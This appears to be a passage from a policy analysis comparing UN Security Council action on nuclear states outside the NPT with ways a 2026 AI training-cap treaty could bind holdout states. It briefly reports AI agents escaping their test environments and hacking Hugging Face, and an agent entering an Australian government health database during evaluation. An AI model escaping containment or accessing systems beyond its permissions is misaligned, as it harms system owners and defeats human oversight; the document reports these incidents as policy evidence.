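Israel refused the Council's request. The IAEA inspects a small research reactor at Soreq that the United States supplied, but not the reactor at Dimona. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and the Council has not repeated the request in a binding form.

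### What the Council asked of India and Pakistan

India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974, and the Council did nothing. In May 1998 India announced five more tests, and Pakistan answered by announcing six. The foreign ministers of the five permanent members met in Geneva on 4 June, and two days later the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1172.

The resolution's verbs vary in strength. The Council "demands" that India and Pakistan refrain from further nuclear tests. It "calls upon" them to stop developing nuclear weapons, to refrain from deploying them, and to stop producing fissile material for them. It "urges" both countries, and all other states outside the NPT, to join the treaty "without delay and without conditions". India and Pakistan could have joined only by disarming, because the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested before 1967.

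The resolution does not cite Chapter VII, although the preamble repeats a 1992 statement by the Council's president that the spread of weapons of mass destruction threatens international peace. "Urges" and "calls upon" were requests, so neither country had a legal duty to join the NPT or disarm. It is less clear whether the demand to stop testing was binding. The Council probably bound North Korea with the same verb, "demands", in resolution 1695, but that resolution also imposed requirements on other states.

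Neither India nor Pakistan has tested since. The resolution may have reinforced that restraint, but India had declared a moratorium before the Council voted, and Pakistan followed a few days after the vote while facing American sanctions. Both rejected the rest of the resolution and kept building weapons. The Council had said it was ready to consider further steps but took none. The United States lifted most of its sanctions on them in 2001, when it wanted their help after the September attacks.

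India and Pakistan have long accepted safeguards on particular sites, usually because a foreign supplier required it. Pakistan's safeguarded sites include its civilian power reactors, several of which China built. These safeguards agreements cover only named equipment and material, and both countries keep inspectors out of the plants that supply their arsenals.

South Sudan is also outside the NPT, according to the Arms Control Association. It became independent in 2011 and has no nuclear weapons programme. Resolution 1172's general appeal to join the treaty covers it in principle, but the Council has never singled it out, and its absence has caused no alarm.

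### India's exemption from the nuclear suppliers' rules

Governments that export nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. In 1992 the group's members agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to the five recognised nuclear powers and to countries that put all their nuclear activities under safeguards. India could not meet that condition without giving up its weapons, and it was short of uranium.

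In 2005 the United States began to seek an exemption for India from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export rules. It wanted closer relations with a large democracy that it saw as a counterweight to China, and American companies hoped to sell reactors. The group had 45 members and decided by consensus. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out for tighter conditions, but the group agreed to the exemption on 6 September 2008.

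India promised to separate its civilian and military sites and to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under permanent safeguards by 2014. It also said it would continue its moratorium on testing, control its exports and support talks on a treaty to end production of weapons material. It did not have to limit its arsenal. The other eight reactors and all the military sites stayed closed to inspectors.

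Supporters could say that the IAEA gained access to more of India's programme than it had through decades of appeals to India to join the NPT. Critics replied that imported fuel for the civilian reactors let India save its own uranium for weapons. They also pointed to resolution 1172, in which the Council "encourages" states to prevent exports that could "in any way assist" the Indian or Pakistani weapons programmes. This was only a recommendation, so suppliers could set it aside without breaking the law. If the Council had written "decides", suppliers would have needed a new resolution first.

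Pakistan asked for a similar exemption and did not get one. China kept building reactors there, claiming that agreements it made before joining the group in 2004 covered them.

### The cases compared

| State | NPT status | Council wording | Binding? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993 | Party that had given notice | "Calls upon" it to reconsider leaving and comply with safeguards (825) | No | Suspended its notice after talks with the United States |
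| North Korea, 2006 | Announced withdrawal in 2003; status disputed | "Decides" that it shall disarm and follow the duties of parties; "demands" its return (1718) | Yes | Five more tests; still armed and under sanctions |
| Israel, 1981 | Never joined | "Calls upon" it to put its facilities under safeguards (487) | Almost certainly not | Dimona still closed to inspectors |
| India, 1998 | Never joined | "Urges" it to join; "demands" an end to tests (1172) | No on joining; arguable on tests | No more tests; still armed; allowed nuclear imports from 2008 |
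| Pakistan, 1998 | Never joined | Same as India (1172) | Same as India | No more tests; still armed; no exemption from the suppliers' rules |
| South Sudan | Never joined | Only the general appeal in 1172 | No | No weapons programme |

Neither the Council's binding order to North Korea nor its requests to India, Pakistan and Israel led those states to disarm. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 India had about 180 warheads, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 50. The order did affect other states' conduct. No UN member may lawfully sell a reactor to North Korea, though suppliers may legally sell them to India.

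### Why the Council treated them differently

North Korea had promised not to build nuclear weapons by joining the NPT, while Israel, India and Pakistan had never made that promise. Du Preez and Potter drew this distinction in 2003, noting that no treaty restrained India and Pakistan when they tested nuclear weapons. Peh and Park argue in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that the NPT and the IAEA also revealed North Korea's violations and gave the international response legitimacy, though they could not stop it from leaving the treaty. The other countries that the Council has ordered to restrict their own nuclear programmes, Iraq in 1991 and Iran from 2006, were also NPT parties.

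Leaving the treaty was not enough to bring a binding order, however. When North Korea withdrew in 2003, the Council could not agree even on a critical statement. It first ordered North Korea to do something about its nuclear programme more than three years later, within a week of the country's nuclear test.

Staying out of the NPT has not always protected a state from binding Council measures either. South Africa did not join until 1991, but in resolution 418 (1977) the Council, acting under Chapter VII, imposed an arms embargo on its apartheid government and decided that all states "shall refrain from any co-operation" with it in making nuclear weapons. The order bound South Africa's potential suppliers and not South Africa itself, so it went less far than resolution 1718.

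Alliances explain more than prior NPT membership, though formal treaties don't reliably predict how permanent members vote. North Korea has had a defence treaty with China since 1961, and China still voted for resolution 1718. Israel has no such treaty with the United States, yet American governments have regularly vetoed resolutions against it. The outcome seems to depend on whether a permanent member is willing to protect the state at that moment. North Korea's relation to the NPT hardly changed after 2003, so prior membership cannot explain why China blocked a statement that year, supported sanctions from 2006 to 2017 and vetoed new ones in 2022. China's and Russia's changing interests can explain these shifts.

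All fifteen Council members voted for each of resolutions 487, 1172 and 1718, so the vote counts add little. Before each vote, the members had settled how far they would go. In 1998, for example, Russia and France opposed sanctions on India, so the Council left sanctions out of resolution 1172.

The size of the nuclear threat is not a good explanation. North Korea's 2006 explosion was probably smaller than one kiloton, while India and Pakistan announced eleven tests between them in 1998 and fought a war in Kashmir the following year. North Korea also worried other governments because it had sold missiles to Iran, Syria, Yemen and Pakistan, and regularly threatened South Korea and Japan. But Pakistan was the base for the Khan network, which sold nuclear technology to customers including North Korea.

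Sanctions on India would also have cost the rest of the world much more than sanctions on North Korea. India had almost a billion people and a growing market in 1998, while North Korea was poor and traded mostly with China. Israel never openly tested a nuclear weapon, so governments that preferred to leave its arsenal alone could do so without ignoring a test.

These explanations are hard to separate because only four nuclear-armed states were outside the treaty, and only one of them had ever joined. Most likely, the 2006 test forced the Council to respond, and its response could be binding because neither China nor Russia was willing to protect North Korea that week. North Korea's past membership gave the drafters a ready set of duties to impose and made harsher treatment than India's easier to justify. If China had taken the same position in October 2006 as in April 2003, North Korea's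 broken promises would probably have brought only another expression of concern.

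## Which foundation would reach which AI holdout

Whether the Security Council could bind an AI holdout would depend on what the permanent members wanted at the time, as it did with North Korea. In late 2026 they disagreed about whether AI needed international rules at all, and the United States opposed them most openly.

### What governments said in 2026

France, which held the Council's presidency in September, called a meeting on AI and international security for the 23rd. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), this was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime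 minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also accessed a government database of health statistics.

France argued that AI gives more people the expertise to carry out cyberattacks or make biological and chemical weapons, which would bring it within the Council's remit. Its foreign minister wanted states to write common rules at the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Britain's foreign secretary said that governments must ensure that AI is safe and its developers are transparent. China's ambassador asked for more cooperation and equal attention to development and security, and The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarised China's position as a call for shared global governance.

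Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that rapid progress was no reason to pause and that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide its own controls on AI and that international dialogue should be based on consensus.

Russia's position is about as hard to reconcile with a Council order as the American one, because such an order overrides national choices and does not need consensus. China supports global governance, but that does not commit it to capping its own training runs or accepting inspections. France's argument concerns people who misuse AI to make weapons, so it supports a resolution like resolution 1540 better than a limit on government-approved training.

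The American refusal dates back to at least September 2025, when Kratsios told the Council that the United States would "totally reject" centralised control of AI by international bodies, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. President Trump repeated the point in the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, rejecting any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, as quoted in Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

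The published accounts of the September meeting do not report any proposal for a binding Council resolution. Four outside experts briefed the members, and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists their requests. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed systems to verify states' commitments and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

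Earlier texts were no stronger. According to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, all then Council members, issued a joint statement on AI and international security on 31 December 2025. It warned about irresponsible use, but a statement by four members cannot bind anyone.

The Council returned to the subject on 24 November 2026, in an open debate on resolving conflicts during rapid technological change. Secretary-General António Guterres called for common baselines for the most advanced systems and a multilateral framework for managing their risks, with independent oversight. The only legally binding agreement he asked for was on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

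### The American and Chinese incident channel

The United States and China have made a narrow deal of their own. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out American export controls on chips. The two governments announced an agreement at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week.

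*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' wording. The two countries will hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses the ordinary term. Neither commitment limits what either country may train or refers to other states.

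By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, but China's public summary did not mention such an exchange.

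Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but gives no terms. It adds that Washington had tightened restrictions on advanced AI chips for China just before the meeting. The channel between the two governments could help them avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not yet give them a limit that they could ask a third state to accept.

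### The Council of Europe's AI convention

A binding treaty on AI already exists, but it regulates something else. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Member states, the European Union and the other states that helped negotiate the text may sign. The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden. China took no part in the negotiations, so it could join only by invitation, which requires the existing parties' unanimous consent. Russia is in the same position, since the organisation expelled it in 2022.

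A party may leave at any time without giving reasons. Its withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since it gave notice, so a state that gave notice on 10 January would no longer be bound from 1 May. That is close to the four months Finke proposes for a cap on training.

The convention requires parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or their companies use AI. It sets no limit on computing power, does not cover national defence, and largely exempts national security and research on systems not yet in use. A holdout could therefore join it and keep training models above the 150 states' cap. The convention also has no trade measures against non-parties.

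### Five holdouts and four foundations

The table assumes that the 150 states have concluded their treaty, which caps training and provides for inspections, and that a general resolution would cap governments' own programmes. For each case, it shows whether the state would be legally bound, whether the measure could pass and whether the state could leave.

| Holdout | General resolution | Treaty alone | Treaty with the Council in reserve | Pressure on non-parties |
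|---|---|---|---|---|
| A permanent member | Would not pass | Bound only if it joins; can leave on notice | Same as the treaty alone, because no order would pass | Not bound; could work on Britain, France or Russia, but hardly on the United States |
| A state that a permanent member protects | Would not pass if the protector opposed the ceiling | Bound only if it joins; can leave on notice | No new order would pass; one adopted earlier would bind it | Not bound; works if the protector has promised to withhold chips |
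| A similar state without a protector | Could pass; bound with no exit | Bound only if it joins; can leave on notice | Could pass if there is evidence of danger; bound with no exit | Not bound; strong if it imports its chips |
| A party that builds up chips and gives notice | Could pass; still bound after leaving | Bound until the notice ends, and by any duty to give up chips before then | Could pass; bound after leaving if the Council acts in time | Not bound after leaving; stops only new supplies |
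| Taiwan | Could pass if China accepts the wording; unclear whether it binds Taiwan | Cannot join as a state; could sign a special agreement and leave on its terms | Special agreement, with the same doubt about Council orders | Not bound; the parties need its chips |

Both Council routes fail against a permanent member or a state it protects, because that member can veto them. It can block a ceiling on its own training runs or an order to shut down data centres in a country it wants to shield. If an American president voted for a ceiling, the next president would inherit the obligation, but the United States could still veto every measure to enforce it.

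### A permanent member

Only a treaty could place a lasting limit on a permanent member that opposes a ceiling set by the Security Council. After Trump's speech, the United States looks the least likely of the five to join such a treaty. A later American government might disagree, and even the current one has agreed to talk to China about testing and incidents. If the treaty allowed withdrawal, any cap would last only as long as the United States and China both wanted it.

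The other parties could put much more pressure on some of the five than on others. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, but making them requires Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory. Those suppliers could in theory cut the United States off. They seem very unlikely to do so to enforce a cap on training, because they rely on American customers and, to varying degrees, on American military protection.

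China has been under American controls on advanced chips since October 2022 and has not accepted limits on its AI. This is weaker evidence that pressure fails than it seems, because the United States has not offered to lift the controls in return for such limits. The September talks dealt with the two subjects separately. A treaty that promised chips to every party that stayed below the cap would offer China that exchange for the first time, though by then China might need foreign chips less.

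Britain, France and Russia have the same veto but import their most advanced chips. President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that France intends to take part in the race to develop frontier models. If France refused a treaty that the United States and China had joined, it could veto Council action, but suppliers could still refuse to sell it chips.

### A state with a protector

Suppose the holdout is a Gulf monarchy with several very large data centres, which American companies built and now rent. If the United States is also outside the treaty, none of the four foundations would constrain the holdout much, because the Council cannot act, the holdout has promised nothing, and its main supplier has no duty to stop supplying it.

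If the United States has joined the treaty, a supply ban in it would forbid American companies to ship chips to any non-party, even a partner that the United States protects by vetoing every Security Council resolution against it. Using the veto does not release a state from its treaty obligations. The parties could therefore put pressure on the holdout through the United States, as long as the United States remained a party and observed the ban.

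Washington might seek an exception, as it did for India in 2008. The treaty could make exceptions harder to obtain by setting conditions in advance, such as requiring the buyer to stay below the cap and admit inspectors. A non-party that met those conditions would be doing most of what the treaty requires.

A standing resolution adopted before the dispute would bind the monarchy without a new vote, but the Council would still have trouble enforcing it. Russia and China do not recognise the sanctions on Iran restored through snapback, and the monarchy's protector would be the country whose companies ran the data centres.

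### A state without a protector

The Council's powers are most useful against a capable state that no permanent member wants to defend. A general resolution could bind that state, unless lawyers' doubts about Council legislation put off too many members. An order addressed only to that state would have a firmer legal basis. The Council could copy the wording it used for North Korea and require the state to follow "the obligations applicable to parties" under the AI treaty.

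The Council would find it easier to declare a threat to the peace if one of the holdout's models had already broken into foreign computers.

A binding Security Council embargo would also cover more countries than the treaty parties' own ban on supplying chips. The UN has 193 members, so if 150 have joined the treaty and one is the holdout, the other 42 have made no promise to withhold chips. A dealer in one of those countries could lawfully resell chips to the holdout. The embargo would require all 42 governments to stop such sales, although some would enforce it poorly.

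North Korea withstood Security Council orders partly because it had its own uranium and reactor. A holdout that imports all its advanced chips would find an embargo harder to withstand, though it could keep using the chips it already had, perhaps for several years.

There may be few such states, because a country that can pay for enormous data centres is a valuable customer, and probably an ally, of at least one permanent member. But a holdout could not be sure of keeping a permanent member's protection, which can disappear quickly, as North Korea found in October 2006.

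### A party that builds up chips and leaves

Suppose a party that is not a permanent member of the Security Council buys the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips over three years. It then gives four months' notice of withdrawal and stays below the cap until the notice period ends. By the estimates in the draft superintelligence agreement, those chips could then take about four months to finish a training run a thousand times above that draft's limit.

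Pressure on non-parties comes too late to prevent this. The other states can stop selling chips to the departing state on the day its withdrawal takes effect, but by then it already has all it needs for the training run. The treaty can do more if it requires a departing state to give up its large clusters during the notice period, as MIRI's drafts would. Inspectors would see a refusal, so the other parties would know of the danger before training began.

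A general Security Council resolution that set its own ceiling would still bind a state that withdrew from the treaty, without a new vote. If the Council were only a backup, its members would have to agree on an order within eight months (four months' notice of withdrawal plus four months of training). They acted well within that time on Syria's chemical weapons but not on Iran's nuclear programme.

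The choice between a general resolution and a reserve power therefore matters most for this kind of holdout. It matters less if the treaty obliges a departing state to give up its chips and the state does so, because the Council would then have little left to do.

### Taiwan

Taiwan matters more as a supplier of chips to everyone who trains AI models than as a place to train them. It is not a UN member, and whether Security Council decisions bind it depends on its disputed legal status. If its factories sold freely, a holdout could buy chips from them that the 150 states refused to sell.

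A special agreement, like the one for Taiwan's nuclear sites, could prevent this. Taiwan's authorities could promise to follow the treaty's supply rules and admit inspectors, in return for being treated as a party for trade purposes. China would have to tolerate the agreement, but would not need to recognise Taiwan as a state. The agreement should say how much notice either side must give to end it, since the treaty's withdrawal clause would not apply.

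Pressure would work poorly if Taiwan refused. The Netherlands could withhold new machines, and American companies could withhold designs, but this would reduce everyone's supply of chips. Taiwan has strong reasons to cooperate with the United States and its other main customers, so it is unlikely to refuse if they have joined. If the United States stays out, Taiwan would probably keep supplying American companies whatever the 150 states decide.

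### Companies that move

The holdouts discussed so far already had large data centres, but a developer could also create a new holdout by moving. A company in a party state that disliked the cap could lease a site in a country with cheap power and no AI industry, and bring its engineers and money. It might not need to move, since it could rent the computers over the internet.

South Sudan's absence from the NPT alarms no one, but its absence from an AI treaty could matter a great deal within a year if someone built a large data centre there. The NPT rarely had this problem because companies did not build nuclear weapons for sale.

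A company's move can also give a holdout a protector. If an American company moves its AI training to a small state that nobody had reason to defend, the United States may veto a Security Council order against that state. It could just as well want the company stopped, especially if the company moved to escape American law, so the 150 states could not count on either reaction.

Each foundation would respond differently:

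- A general resolution would let the new host approve the run, unless it included a ceiling on what governments may license.
- A treaty alone would not bind the host. It could still oblige the parties to forbid their own companies and citizens to train above the cap anywhere, including on rented computers abroad.
- With the Council in reserve, the members could order the host to stop the run, but they would have to notice it in time.
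- Supply controls would make it hard to equip the new site, unless the company had bought its chips before it left and could get them out of the country.

The parties' ban on their own companies' and citizens' activity abroad looks the most useful, because it needs neither the host state's consent nor the Security Council's. It would be weakest against a company that had moved its headquarters, staff and owners out of the parties' reach. Even then, the parties could exclude its services from their markets.

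### How AI differs from nuclear material

Non-party measures are more promising for AI than they were for the NPT because AI developers depend on a handful of chip suppliers, while a state seeking nuclear weapons can find uranium in many countries.

A trained model is much harder to control than plutonium. Its weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Running it requires far fewer chips than training it.

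IAEA inspectors can compare the amount of plutonium a state declares with the amount they measure, and a state that sends a kilogram abroad no longer has it. A model's weights can be copied, so an inspector who saw a state delete them could not know that no copy remained. Goldschmidt's proposal to seal a withdrawing state's equipment and remove it from the country could work for chips, but not for a model the state had already trained.

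A cap on training also does not restrict models that developers have already published. A holdout can download one and use its limited supply of chips to improve it. At the September meeting, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argued for greater use of open-source AI to keep a few companies and countries from holding all the power. Xinhua quotes him as calling this "asymmetry" the biggest risk. His approach is hard to combine with chip denial, because each published model reduces how much training a holdout must do itself.

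A Council order can achieve much more before a training run ends than afterwards. After North Korea's first nuclear test, the Council could still demand the country's plutonium in Resolution 1718, and North Korea could in principle have handed all of it over. Once a holdout had finished training a dangerous model, the Council could forbid it to run the model or share the weights, but no inspection could confirm that every copy had been deleted.

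AI can also cause harm abroad while it is still in testing, which might help the Council find a threat to the peace. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI agent entered parts of Australia's health statistics service in June 2026 during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records. An incident of that size would hardly justify Chapter VII measures, but a series of worse ones would give the Council firmer evidence than forecasts. In the Australian case the developer was American, so the United States could have vetoed any order.
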